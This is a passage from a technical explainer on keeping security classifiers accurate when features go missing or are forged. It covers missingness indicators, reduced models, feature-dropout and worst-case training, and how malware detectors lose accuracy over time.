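Catoire and colleagues distinguish two probabilities a model might estimate when a feature is missing. The first uses only the values that are present, while the second also uses the fact that a value is missing. Their example is predicting a severe brain injury from whether a patient takes blood thinners. Patients with a brain injury often cannot tell anyone what medicines they take, so a missing answer is a warning sign, and a model that uses it will be more accurate.

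The extra "lookup failed" feature, or missingness indicator, gives the example filter this information. Suppose that, among first-time senders, lookups normally fail four times as often for phishing as for legitimate mail, perhaps because attackers favor obscure registries. A failed lookup then multiplies the odds of phishing by four, and the client's score rises from 10% to 32%, which is correct on an ordinary day. During an outage, lookups fail for everybody, so a failure is no longer evidence of phishing. The right score is 10% again, but the model still gives 32%, and with a threshold of 20% it quarantines mail from every first-time sender.

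Attackers can exploit the opposite pattern. Suppose the failures in the training data came mostly from harmless small organizations whose registries publish no dates, so that a failed lookup divides the odds by four. A first-time sender with a failed lookup then scores 2.8%. An attacker with a new domain, who would otherwise score 62%, can get that lower score by registering the domain with one of those registries. Because the attacker controls whether the value is missing, the attacker gains more when the model gives a missing value more weight.

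In simulations by Catoire and colleagues, methods that used which values were missing as information came close to the best possible accuracy under all five mechanisms tested for producing missing values. However, each simulation used the same mechanism for the training and test data. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) likewise states that the observed values and a record of what is missing are enough for the best possible prediction if the pattern of gaps stays the same. It instead proposes training models to rely less on features that are often missing. This helps with a lookup that often fails, but gives the model no reason to avoid one that has never failed before.

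The pattern of missing values can also change because a feature becomes more available. Varoquaux, in *classification model that can handle missing values w/o learning from missing values*, a thread on scikit-learn's mailing list, quotes a user whose training data lacked a group of useful features in 90% of examples. The examples with those features were much more often positive. In the test data the features were always present, and the model, which had associated their presence with positive cases, predicted far too many positives. A security team could have the same problem if it used to buy extra data only for suspicious items and then bought a feed that supplies it for every item.

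It helps to record why a value is missing. If the registry publishes no date, that is a fact about the domain, and a model can use it as long as somebody checks that attackers haven't started to exploit it. But when the lookup service fails to answer during a minute when most lookups are failing, the missing value has nothing to do with the message, so the averaged score of 10% is the right one.

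### How much accuracy is lost

The broadest measurements use general tabular data (data in rows and columns) and include no security data. In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained 24 kinds of model with every feature present, then removed features from the test data. Their 12 data sets covered subjects such as credit risk, heart disease and penguins. Each removal took away a whole column, as a feature outage does, and the software filled the gap with the feature's average or most common value in the training data. The researchers removed features singly, in order of importance (starting with either the most or the least important), or at random.

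In a second study, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, added TabPFN v2, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables, which can classify new data without further training. The table gives average accuracy on the four data sets with two classes as random features disappear. (The two papers give the same losses for the models they share, but the first defines them as fractions of the original accuracy and the second as plain differences. The table follows the second.)

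| Share of features removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 86.9% | 83.4% | 76.4% | 71.4% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 84.2% | 76.6% | 62.4% | 58.1% |
| Plain neural network | 80.5% | 78.1% | 74.3% | 69.8% |
| ModernNCA (compares items with similar training examples) | 86.9% | 70.8% | 59.8% | 56.8% |
| TabPFN v2 | 85.2% | 80.9% | 72.5% | 63.5% |

CatBoost and ModernNCA tie for first when every feature is present, but CatBoost is nearly 13 points ahead when one feature in five is missing. The plain neural network starts last and overtakes XGBoost once the first features are removed. Models that were more accurate with complete data also tended to be more accurate with missing features, but an operator who chose on that basis could have picked ModernNCA instead of CatBoost.

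We can probably learn little about XGBoost's default branches from its figures, because the researchers filled every gap with an average or common value, so the program never received a missing one. They considered using each model's own method of handling gaps but chose a uniform one. This makes the comparison fairer but less useful to an operator who wants to know how XGBoost would behave as normally installed. Accuracy is also a poor measure when 1% of mail is phishing, since a filter that flags nothing is 99% accurate.

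How much performance drops depends heavily on which features are missing. Cheng and colleagues added up how strongly each removed feature correlated with the right answer, and this sum had a correlation of 0.74 with the loss of performance. Removing a nearly irrelevant feature sometimes improved results slightly.

The few measurements on security data show the same pattern. *McNdroid* (2026), a collection of Android apps for testing malware detectors over several years, includes a test in which a detector trained on all the features loses a whole group of them. Without static features, which come from examining an app's code without running it, the F1 score fell sharply in nearly every test year. Without dynamic features, which come from watching the app run, the score fell only a little, and in several years it rose slightly. An operator of this detector could tolerate losing the expensive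 system that runs the apps far better than losing the simple code scanner.

*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) tested a method that links attacks on different AI agents to the same campaign. It measured AUC, the chance that the method ranks a related pair of attacks above an unrelated one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. On the main data set, AUC fell from 0.818 to 0.792 when 30% of the logged events were missing at random, and to 0.757 when half were. Deleting the text of the prompts reduced it to 0.784. In two further tests, with the agent frameworks LangGraph and OpenClaw, losing half the events lowered AUC by less than 0.02, while losing the prompts lowered it by 0.10 and 0.12. Missing timestamps made no difference because the method gave them no weight. All of these deletions were made artificially in existing logs, with no attacker choosing which records to remove. An attacker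 who could choose would presumably remove the prompts.

### A separate model for each pattern of absence

A system can switch to a model trained without the missing feature instead of repairing the input. Engineers build this model by deleting the domain age column from the complete training data and training again. This reduced model estimates P(y | x_o) directly, so it gives the averaged score without averaging at scoring time.

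Retraining a model without a feature's column gives different weights from deleting that feature's term in the formula. Suppose 0.5% of mail from known senders comes from new domains. A reduced version of the two-feature filter then starts at −3.93 and adds 1.77 for a first-time sender, instead of the full version's 1.5. The weight is higher because it now also reflects part of the evidence that domain age used to supply.

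Saar-Tsechansky and Provost compared reduced models with imputation on 15 data sets. To make the test hard, they removed the features in the top two levels of a decision tree, which were the ones it relied on most. Compared with having every feature, accuracy fell by an average of 3.8% with reduced models, 8.7% when the system predicted the missing values, and 13.0% with C4.5's weighted branches. Reduced models were more accurate than predicting the missing values on 14 of the 15 data sets. With logistic classifiers, they were more accurate on all 15, although the average advantage was only 2.6 points.

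The main reason is redundancy. If two features carry the same information, a decision tree needs only one and leaves out the other. When the feature it uses goes missing, the tree can't use the other one, even though it is still available. A reduced model trained without the first feature will have learned to use the second. The retraining experiments in *TabFSBench* fit this explanation, since models trained on only the remaining features consistently did better than models trained on all the features and then tested with some missing.

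Reduced models can become too numerous, because each pattern of missing features needs its own. K features that can fail independently produce up to 2^K patterns, which is 16 for the example filter's four features and more than a million for 20. In practice, outages affect whole services, and one service often supplies many features. If 20 features come from three services, there are only eight patterns. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost also tested hybrids that keep reduced models for the most important patterns and use imputation for the rest. These did better than imputation alone, even with little storage.

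The training data for a reduced model determines whether the model treats a missing feature as evidence. For outages, it is clearly better to train on all messages with the column deleted, because this provides plenty of examples and prevents the model from using the failed lookup as a signal. A model trained only on messages whose lookup really failed will learn whatever the failure used to indicate, and it will have few examples to learn from if the pattern of missing features is rare.

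Even eight models are a burden, since engineers have to test each one, set its threshold and retrain it as the mail changes. *Knockout* (2024) adds that separate models share no information, although their tasks are closely related. For instance, the model without domain age has to learn about suspicious links from scratch, even if the full model has already learned about them. A single model can handle all the patterns of missing features if its training includes examples with features deliberately removed.

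## Training a classifier to work without some of its features

Feature-dropout training, which deliberately removes some features from training examples, lets one classifier replace many reduced models. It also prepares the classifier for outages that have never happened, because engineers can simulate them.

### The recipe

Shiebler described a simple version in 2022:

1. List the K features that an outage could take away.
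2. Pick N training examples at random and copy them.
3. In each copy, overwrite at least one of the listed features with the default that the production system would supply.
4. Add the copies, with their original labels, to the training data.
5. Damage a set of test examples in the same way and measure how well the classifier does on them.

Engineers should split the data into training and test sets before making any copies. Otherwise a test message may have a near-duplicate in the training set, and the results will look too good.

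The idea of corrupted copies is older. In *Regularization Through Feature Knock Out*, Wolf and Martin (2005) reasoned that a learning algorithm has to produce a more robust classifier if it can't determine which parts of the data are reliable.

People who work with neural networks usually use "dropout" to mean switching off some of the network's hidden units (the intermediate values it computes) at random during training, rather than its input features. This helps keep the network from fitting chance patterns in the training data. The network still receives every input feature, so it can depend entirely on domain age as long as it spreads that dependence over several hidden units. The mathematics differs too. According to *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024), dropout in a linear model amounts to a penalty on squared weights, while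 in a network with one hidden layer it leads to a penalty on the weight matrix as a whole.

The default value in step 3 can weaken the feature if real messages also have that value. In the example of a million messages, 4,000 of the 5,000 with a domain age of zero are phishing. If engineers add 100,000 copies with the age set to zero, 1% of them phishing, only 5,000 of the 105,000 messages with an age of zero are phishing, or 4.8%. The model then nearly loses one of its best features for days when the lookup works. If the copies carry the "lookup failed" marker instead, 80% of the messages with an age of zero are still phishing. The production system then has to send the same marker during an outage, or the model will receive an input that was not in its training data.

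### Removing features that fail together

Suppose a filter has 20 features, eight of which come from one service. If engineers remove each feature independently from 20% of the copies, all eight will be missing together in fewer than three copies per million. The model therefore gets almost no training for an outage of that service. Worse, it learns to make up for one missing feature with the other seven, which an outage would also remove.

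The remedy is to pick a service at random and remove everything it supplies. *Sequential Modality Dropout for Robust Multi-Modal Sequential Recommendation* (2026) tested this with systems that predict which product a customer will choose next. During training, the researchers removed a whole kind of input at once, such as all the text, and then measured how often the right product appeared among the top ten suggestions. With the input missing for 95% of products, the system kept 61% of its original performance, compared with 22% without this training.

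A list of suppliers doesn't always show which features fail together. In the example filter, domain age and link reputation come from different databases, but both lookups may use the same network connection. Past incident reports help identify these groups, and so does switching off one component at a time in a test environment to see which features disappear.

Some outages leave stale values instead of defaults. Engineers can simulate these by looking up links from the training messages in an old copy of the reputation database. A week-old copy lacks the newest attacks, so some phishing links will have clean reputations, and the model will learn how far to rely on the other features.

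If the records already contain real gaps, engineers can reuse them. *CACTI* (2025), a method for filling in missing values, copies the pattern of gaps from one record to another, so features that tend to go missing together still do. The same approach would work for feature-dropout training, though it can't supply the pattern of an outage that hasn't happened yet.

### How much to remove

Engineers should include many more copies without domain age than they would need to match the real frequency of outages. If the lookup fails on one day in a hundred, matching that rate in a training set of a million messages would produce 10,000 such copies. Only about 100 of those would be phishing, which is very little to learn from.

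Recent work mostly varies the share of features removed during training. *SHIFT* (2026), which predicts patients' survival from genomic data, removes between none and half of each patient's features, drawing a new number in each round of training. The limit of one half gave the most consistent results across groups of patients. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) draws a rate between 0 and 100% for each example and removes each feature with that probability. It also leaves 15% of the examples complete, removes every feature from another 5%, and gives the model a list of which features are present. It allows up to twice as many passes through the data as for a model trained only on complete examples.

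Some training examples should keep all their features. If each of 20 features has a 20% chance of being removed, only 1.2% of examples will stay complete by chance. *Improving Deep Tabular Learning* (2025) warns that a model trained only on incomplete examples can do worse when it gets a complete one. *MaskTab* (2026), a method for industrial classification, treats this as a distribution shift caused by the training itself. It trains the model to reconstruct values in records where some were deliberately hidden, but to classify records with only their natural gaps. Compared with doing both tasks on the records with hidden values, this raised AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy, by 1.14%. Shiebler's recipe already keeps the original examples, which is a good reason to prefer it to removing features from every example.

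### What random removal does to the weights

A small example shows how feature-dropout training changes a linear model. Two phishing filters use the same four warning signs, each with the value 1 when present, and the same starting score, or bias, of −3.5. The lopsided filter has weights of 5, 1, 1 and 1, and the even filter has weights of 2, 2, 2 and 2. A phishing message with all four signs scores 4.5 on both filters, which corresponds to a 99% probability of phishing.

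| | Lopsided (5, 1, 1, 1) | Even (2, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| All four features | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| First feature lost | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Any other feature lost | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| First and one other lost | −1.5 | 0.5 |

When the first feature is missing and the software fills in a zero, the lopsided filter's score falls to −0.5, or 38%, and the even filter's to 2.5, or 92%. At a threshold of 50%, only the even filter still catches the message. But the lopsided filter scores higher if one of the other features fails instead. If all four are equally likely to fail, both filters' scores average 2.5 after a single loss. They differ only in how much the score varies with the feature lost, and random removal penalises that variation.

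The penalty is easy to derive for a linear model that predicts a target y as Σ w_j x_j and trains on squared error. Remove each feature independently with probability q, and divide the survivors by 1 − q so that the average value of each feature stays the same. The damaged value x̃_j then has mean x_j and variance x_j² · q / (1 − q). The expected squared error of any random prediction is the squared error of its mean plus its variance, so

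E[(y − Σ w_j x̃_j)²] = (y − Σ w_j x_j)² + q / (1 − q) · Σ w_j² x_j².

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second grows with the square of each feature's contribution, so it penalizes one large contribution more than several small ones with the same total. With q at 20%, the penalty on the example message is 7 for the lopsided filter and 4 for the even one.

A real outage doesn't rescale the surviving features. If training leaves out the rescaling too, the prediction in the first term shrinks to (1 − q) Σ w_j x_j, and the factor on the penalty becomes q(1 − q). The best weights are then larger than in the rescaled version by a factor of 1 / (1 − q). At q = 20%, this makes predictions 25% larger when every feature is present. Keeping the undamaged originals in the training set reduces this distortion, and a model that receives missing-value markers can correct for it.

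The formula also shows why it matters to group features that fail together. When features are removed as a group, the penalty applies to the square of their combined contribution. Suppose one service contributes 5 points to a score. If all 5 points come from one feature, they add 25 to the sum in the penalty. If they are spread evenly over eight features that engineers remove independently, they add only about 3, even though a single failure would still remove all eight features. If engineers remove the eight as a group, the points add 25 again.

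Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, worked out the general result for a family of models that includes logistic classifiers. For these the penalty is approximately

½ · q / (1 − q) · Σ p(1 − p) w_j² x_j²,

summed over all examples and features, where p is the predicted probability. The new factor p(1 − p) is largest for uncertain predictions. A message that scores 99% adds only a twenty-fifth as much, for the same weights and values, as one that scores 50%. A feature also adds nothing on messages where its value is zero. Training can therefore leave a large weight on a feature that is rarely present but nearly decisive when it is.

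Dropout training's light penalty on rare but predictive features is often useful. In a simulation, Wager and colleagues hid the signal in 50 features, each active 4% of the time, among 1,000 irrelevant ones. On test examples with at least one useful feature active, dropout training reached 73% accuracy, against 66% for an ordinary penalty on squared weights. But a hit in the link database is also a rare, predictive feature, so random removal may do little to reduce a logistic filter's dependence on it. The approximate formula for the dropout penalty also tends to understate the penalty for very confident predictions, so it is better for an operator worried about outages to test one than to rely on the formula.

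### Training against the worst loss

Random removal prepares a classifier for typical failures, but attackers who can cause an outage, or choose which warning signs to leave out of a message, will choose whatever does the most damage. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) therefore trained classifiers against an imaginary opponent who removes K features from each training example, choosing those whose loss does the most damage.

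They used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·s), where s is the score and y is +1 for phishing and −1 for legitimate mail. This loss is zero only if the score is on the right side of the threshold by at least 1. Each feature contributes y·w_j·x_j towards the right answer, so the opponent's best move is simply to remove the K largest contributions. Training then minimises the total of

max(0, 1 − y·s + the sum of the K largest y·w_j·x_j)

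over all examples, plus the usual penalty on squared weights. With K = 1, the lopsided filter has a loss of 1.5 on the example message and the even filter has none. Standard optimization software can find the best weights, but the problem is much larger than ordinary training because it has extra variables for every feature of every example.

This opponent can remove different features from each message, as could an attacker who rewrites messages one at a time. An outage removes the same features from every message. Globerson and Roweis also formulated this milder case, but found it practical only when there were few enough combinations of features to try them all, which rules out problems with hundreds of separate words or pixels. An operator with three services has only three single failures to consider, so this version may be more useful for outages than it looked in 2006.

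In *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) assigned each feature a value that reflects how informative it is. They limited the total value of the features the opponent can remove, instead of the number. They also capped the size of every weight and required the classifier to be more confident when it had more features left. Written out directly, the problem needs a constraint for every set the opponent could remove, which is more than four million constraints per email if there are 57 features of equal value and the opponent can remove five. They replaced it with a problem whose size grows only in proportion to the number of examples times the number of features. The new problem is equivalent to the original when the features have equal values, and a close approximation when they don't.

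The original experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since they used linear classifiers and small data sets. Globerson and Roweis trained on just 50 emails at a time and tested on 300, from two collections:

- 4,601 emails, 39.4% of them spam, described by 57 terms
- 5,000 emails from one researcher's mailbox, 40% of them spam, described by 185 terms

They compared their method with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, while removing up to 50 features from the test emails. On the first collection, their method made fewer errors even with no features removed. On the second, it made fewer errors until about 20 features were removed, after which both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class. Part of the advantage probably came from less overfitting, since there were only 50 training emails. They also tuned their method on examples damaged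 in the same way as the test emails, but an operator won't always know in advance what the damage will be.

Dekel and colleagues tested their methods on the same 4,601 emails, on 569 medical records with 10 features each, and on two sets of handwritten digits with 256 and 784 pixels per image. Their methods beat the SVM in every experiment but one. They also clearly beat an improved version of Globerson and Roweis's method on the digits, and roughly matched it on the emails and medical records. The researchers attribute this difference to redundancy, since neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, while the features in the emails and medical records had fewer substitutes. A filter with four features is more like the medical records than the digits.

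### Even weights as a defense

Other researchers tried directly to spread weight evenly across features. *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness* (Kolcz and Teo, 2009) is an early example, presented at a conference on email and spam. One simple method is to train many linear classifiers on random subsets of the features and average their weights. When a strong feature is absent from a subset, the classifier must give weight to its substitutes, and averaging preserves some of that weight.

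*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) makes the idea more rigorous with SecSVM, an SVM with upper and lower limits on every weight. If features range from 0 to 1, changing one can lower the score by at most the largest weight. The attacker therefore needs at least as many changes as the score divided by that weight. For the example message, that minimum is one change against the lopsided filter and three against the even one. An operator can set tighter limits for features that attackers find easy to change.

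SecSVM was tested on 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious Android apps, described by 10,000 features, most of which record whether an app contains a particular component, permission or command. With the false positive rate set at 1%, a simulated attacker could reduce the ordinary SVM's recall to about 60% by changing two features per app. Reducing SecSVM's recall to the same level took 15 changes per app. Without an attack, SecSVM detected slightly less malware than the ordinary SVM. SecSVM is still used for comparison. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study with 379,680 simulated attacks by modified Android malware, lists it as the robust version of the standard linear detector.

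Worst-case training and limits on weights lead to similar classifiers. *Robust Large Margin Approaches for Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Torkamani, 2016) reports experiments in which many of a classifier's weights ended up at the maximum after it was trained against a worst-case opponent. Torkamani recommends random dropout against "mediocre adversaries", who lack the knowledge or computing power to find the best attack and try many random changes instead. That probably describes a lot of phishing, but it doesn't describe a patient attacker who can test messages against the filter.

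Even weights can also make a filter quarantine legitimate messages. A legitimate message may lack the first warning sign but have the other three. If the software fills in missing values with zero, this message looks identical to a phishing message whose first feature is missing. The even filter quarantines both, while the lopsided filter delivers both. With 99 legitimate messages for every phishing one, the even filter could easily do more harm than good on ordinary days. A marker that distinguishes missing values from real zeros solves this for models that can use it.

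### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The most useful recent numbers come from *MIRRAMS*, in which Lee, Kang and Kim (2025) trained several kinds of model on ten general data sets. They removed 0%, 15% or 30% of the values from the training data and did the same to the test data. The table gives average AUC in percent for the tests in which a value's chance of being missing depended only on recorded values.

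| | Trained on complete data, tested on complete data | Trained on complete data, tested with 30% missing | Trained with 30% missing, tested on complete data | Trained with 30% missing, tested with 30% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 91.2 | 75.3 | 89.7 | 86.2 |
| CatBoost | 89.8 | 84.0 | 88.7 | 85.6 |
| Plain neural network | 77.4 | 69.4 | 79.8 | 78.0 |
| Logistic classifier | 72.0 | 63.9 | 69.1 | 65.1 |
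| MIRRAMS | 91.9 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 87.1 |

When trained with gaps in the data, XGBoost lost 1.5 points on complete data but gained almost 11 when values were missing, which is well worth it for anyone who expects outages. The neural network improved in both tests. The logistic classifier lost 2.9 points and gained only 1.3, presumably because its weight for each feature is fixed, so it can't rely more on one feature when another is missing. An operator with a simple linear filter may therefore do better with reduced models.

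Shiebler's recipe should lose less accuracy than these figures suggest, because it keeps the complete originals, while these models permanently lost the removed values. MIRRAMS itself is closer to the recipe, because it trains on each example both as recorded and with a further 20% of the features hidden. It also penalises the model when its prediction for the damaged version disagrees with a confident prediction for the original. This penalty needs no labels, so it would suit email, where labels arrive late or never. On complete data, MIRRAMS scored 91.9, and 90.8 when Lee and colleagues switched off the training on labels for the damaged versions. In this case hiding features improved accuracy on complete data, probably by reducing overfitting, although hiding too many made the results worse. All of these missing values were scattered across the records, so the figures are weaker evidence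 about outages that remove a whole column.

*zScore-N* (2026), the study closest to security, found a clearer loss of accuracy on clean records. It describes a neural network that imitates a formula for rating the trustworthiness of cryptocurrency wallets. The production system records missing inputs as zeros, so the developers put zeros into the training data and added markers for them. In one test with missing inputs, the formula's ratings moved by 36.9 points and the new network's by 11.2. The ratings of an ordinary network, trained without these changes, moved slightly more than the formula's. On clean records, the new network's ratings differed from the formula's by 7.96 points, compared with 0.86 for the ordinary network. The developers consider this worthwhile because 65.2% of real wallets have at least one input missing. Their test measures only how far ratings move, so a network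 that gave every wallet the same rating would score perfectly. An operator of a phishing filter should instead measure recall and false positives during the simulated outage.

### When the training doesn't help

Training cannot replace information that no other feature carries. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) tested a system that detects events with eight sensors. Training with missing sensors raised AUC from 0.741 to 0.982 when four sensors were gone, but only from 0.543 to 0.586, not much better than guessing, when seven were gone. With all sensors working, the models trained with and without missing sensors both scored a perfect 1.000, so the test was too easy to show whether this training lowers AUC slightly. If a mail filter has no substitute for domain age, its operator has to add a feature that carries similar information or hold mail from new senders until the lookup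 recovers.

The training can also simulate the wrong kind of feature loss. Someone may change the default for a missing value from zero to −1 a year after the model was trained, or move two features onto the same server. A test that repeats the original simulation will still give good results, because it contains the same mistake. It's safer to switch off the real service in a test environment, record what reaches the model, and use those records for the damaged test set. Even then, the test won't account for changes in the mail during an outage, such as attackers noticing and sending more.

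Forged values are the hardest case. When an attacker sends phishing from a hijacked old domain, the lookup works, so there is no missing-value marker to shift the model's reliance to other features. These markers make feature-dropout training more accurate in an outage, but they leave the model just as dependent on a feature that appears to be working.

Even weights give some protection here, though less than against missing values. Suppose a forged feature can take the value −1, a sign of legitimacy, instead of 0. One forgery lowers the even filter's score on the example message from 4.5 to 0.5, as much as losing two features, and a second lowers it to −3.5. Attackers who can make a small change to every feature lower both filters' scores by the same amount, because the drop depends on the sum of the weights, which is 8 for both. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* therefore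 recommends choosing the penalty on the weights to fit the kind of attack.

Random errors are easier to withstand than errors an attacker chooses. *Exogenous Dropout* (2026) tested forecasting models that use side inputs, in one case to predict electricity prices. Random noise in those inputs degraded one model's performance by 11% if it had trained with the side inputs sometimes removed, and by 29% if it hadn't. Forged features aren't random, so a filter that has to withstand them needs adversarial training, which uses examples altered the way an attacker would alter them.

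## How quickly security classifiers lose accuracy

Outages are temporary, but attackers and ordinary users keep changing their behavior, so a classifier usually loses accuracy if nobody retrains it. For a long time it was hard to tell from published research how quickly this happens, because the decline didn't show up in most tests.

### Why random splits exaggerate performance

The usual test shuffles all the labelled examples, trains the classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. Suppose a phishing campaign in June sends the example filter 1,000 nearly identical messages. A shuffle that holds back a fifth of the mail for testing puts about 800 of them in the training set, so the filter easily recognises the other 200. In real use, the filter has not trained on similar messages when a new campaign begins. If it catches 98% of phishing from campaigns it has trained on and 60% from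 new ones, the shuffled test will show a recall of about 98%. If half of next month's phishing comes from new campaigns, recall that month will be 79%.

Malware has the same problem because it comes in families, groups of programs that share code or behavior. A shuffled test trains the detector on later members of a family and then tests it on earlier ones. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that this had inflated the published results for Android malware detectors, some of which had F1 scores as high as 99%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only when both are.

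The other common mistake is to test on a higher proportion of malware than occurs in practice, which raises precision and therefore F1. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the example filter has an F1 of 62% when 1% of mail is phishing and 94% when half is.

In the extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) measured both effects on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They used Drebin, a well-known linear malware detector whose features include an app's permissions and the system functions it calls. The table gives Drebin's F1 when the training and test sets had the same share of malware.

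| | 10% malware | 90% malware |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled apps from all five years | 85% | 98% |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2018 | 47% | 80% |

A researcher who made both mistakes would report 98% for a detector that scores 47% under realistic conditions. Training on future apps probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 85% and 47%, though, because the shuffled version also had five years of apps to train on instead of one.

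### TESSERACT's rules and the area under time

The two *TESSERACT* papers set out three rules for a sound test:

1. Every training item must be older than every test item.
2. In each test period, the malicious and legitimate items must come from the same span of time.
3. The share of malicious items in the test must be close to the share in real use.

The second rule, that the malware and legitimate apps must come from the same period, is the least obvious. If all the malware in a collection is older than the legitimate apps, a detector can separate them by looking for system functions that didn't exist when the malware was written, so it learns to tell old apps from new ones. Breaking this rule doesn't always raise the score. In Kan and colleagues' experiment, Drebin's F1 was only 30% when the malware and legitimate apps came from different periods.

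The third rule requires the test set to contain a realistic share of malware. Published estimates for Android ranged from about 6% to 16%, and the study used 10%. Engineers can still train on whatever mix works best, and training on a higher share of malware makes a detector flag more apps as malicious. When that share rose from 10% to 95%, Drebin's average recall over four years rose from 39% to 75%, but its false alarms rose from 3,201 to 48,891. The mix chosen to maximise F1 improved the four-year result by only one point, so rebalancing the training data does little to stop a detector from getting worse as it ages.

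A test that follows these rules produces a series of scores, one for each month or other period. The area under time, or AUT, summarises them in one number. If f(k) is the score in period k and there are N periods,

AUT = 1 / (N − 1) · Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. For scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, the averages of neighboring scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.45. They add up to 1.85, and dividing by 3 gives an AUT of 0.617, or 61.7%. The ordinary average is 62.5%. The two differ because the AUT gives the first and last periods half the weight of the others.

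AUT makes it easy to compare detectors, but it says nothing about the direction of change. The same four scores in reverse order also give 61.7%, as does a detector that scores 61.7% every month. An operator deciding when to retrain needs the whole series. Drebin's AUT over the four test years was 50%, for example, but year by year it was 72%, 51%, 39% and 39%. (The four-year AUT differs from the 47% in the table because it counts every month equally, however many apps the month contains.)

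The length of the test can also change which detector looks best. In Pendlebury and colleagues' original experiments, a neural network seemed to age better than the older methods. In the longer test, a neural network using the same features as Drebin outperformed Drebin in the second year, 55% to 51%, but then fell behind and finished with an AUT of 49%.

The first rule covers the age of the items but not the age of their labels. Researchers usually label apps with antivirus verdicts collected long afterwards. A detector trained at the end of 2014 would have had only the verdicts available then, some of them wrong, so even a careful test can somewhat overstate its accuracy.

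### Android detectors without retraining

The most recent measurements come from *REPLICANT*, which tested seven Android malware detectors without retraining them, as a baseline for its simulated attacks. It used 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malware. It trained the detectors on apps from 2021 and, in separate runs, on apps from 2022, then tested them on later apps in date order. The average F1 was 80.4% in the first test month. Over three years it was 26.7%, measured as an AUT and averaged over the two training years.

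An F1 of 26.7% is very poor. With that score, a detector whose alarms were correct four times out of five would catch only 16% of the malware. Because 26.7% is an average over the whole period, the scores near the end were probably lower.

All seven detectors scored much lower over three years than in the first month, and their ranking changed. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had the highest score in the first month (83.3%) but the lowest over three years (23.5%). DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), went from last (76.8%) to first (36.0%). An operator who picks a detector by its first-month score may therefore pick the one whose score will fall most.

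Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tracked detectors over a longer period in *LAMDA*, using just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained the detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year to test them on apps of about the same age. The table gives results for LightGBM, which builds boosted trees much as XGBoost does.

| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Legitimate apps flagged |
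|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The F1 column is hard to interpret because the share of malware changes so much. It is nearly half in the first two years but 1.6% in 2024, and the 2025 data contain 23 malicious apps among 44,663. A detector that caught all 23 and flagged 1% of the legitimate apps would have an F1 of 9% that year. The share of malware missed is much better evidence because it doesn't depend on how much malware there is. It rose from under 2% to well over half.

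Performance also declined unevenly, dropping sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovering between 2019 and 2022, and dropping again in 2024. Haque and colleagues ran the same kind of test on API Graph, an older Android collection, after training on apps from 2012. LightGBM's F1 fell from 86.0% in 2013 to 66.8% in 2014, but averaged 68.2% from 2015 to 2018. So the rate of decay varies even for Android.

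Serious losses can also come within months. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which the F1 score of an Android detector trained on a year of data fell from 99% to 76% after six months.

### Windows files and network traffic

Detectors for Windows programs seem to hold up better, at least for a few months. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files of six types, the same number from each week. They trained LightGBM on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the next 12. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 94.5% of the malware. Its AUC was 0.998 for Windows programs. Android files had the lowest AUC, 0.987, even with their own detector, although that detector used fewer kinds of features.

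Joyce and colleagues conclude that their features resist drift over short periods. This is plausible, but they infer it only from the detector's high scores. Measuring how much accuracy the detector had lost would require comparing those scores with its scores on files from the training period. Twelve weeks is also much shorter than the three years in *REPLICANT*, and half of the test files were malware.

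BODMAS is another collection of Windows malware that records each file's date and family. It covers too short a period to show long-term decay, but Alharbi and Syed plan to use it to test detectors on families that are absent from the training data. Such tests can help show why a detector fails on newer files, which a test by date alone can't do.

Network intrusion detectors also lose accuracy over time. Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, tested detectors on UGR16, a collection of internet traffic that contains attacks. They measured lasting performance with a score called retained expectancy, which isn't comparable with F1. By the last test interval, the score was 0.383 for a detector that used basic records of network connections and 0.603 for one that used features chosen for stability. The gap suggests that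 how quickly a detector's performance declines depends heavily on the features it uses.

### New families, changed families, changed software and changed labels

New malware families are the explanation for the loss of accuracy with the strongest evidence. In Haque and colleagues' data, 179 of the 375 families found in 2016 had not appeared before. Malicious apps that shared a family with no other app also rose from about 3% of the malware in 2013 to 66% in 2020. A detector can't learn much about these apps from related ones.

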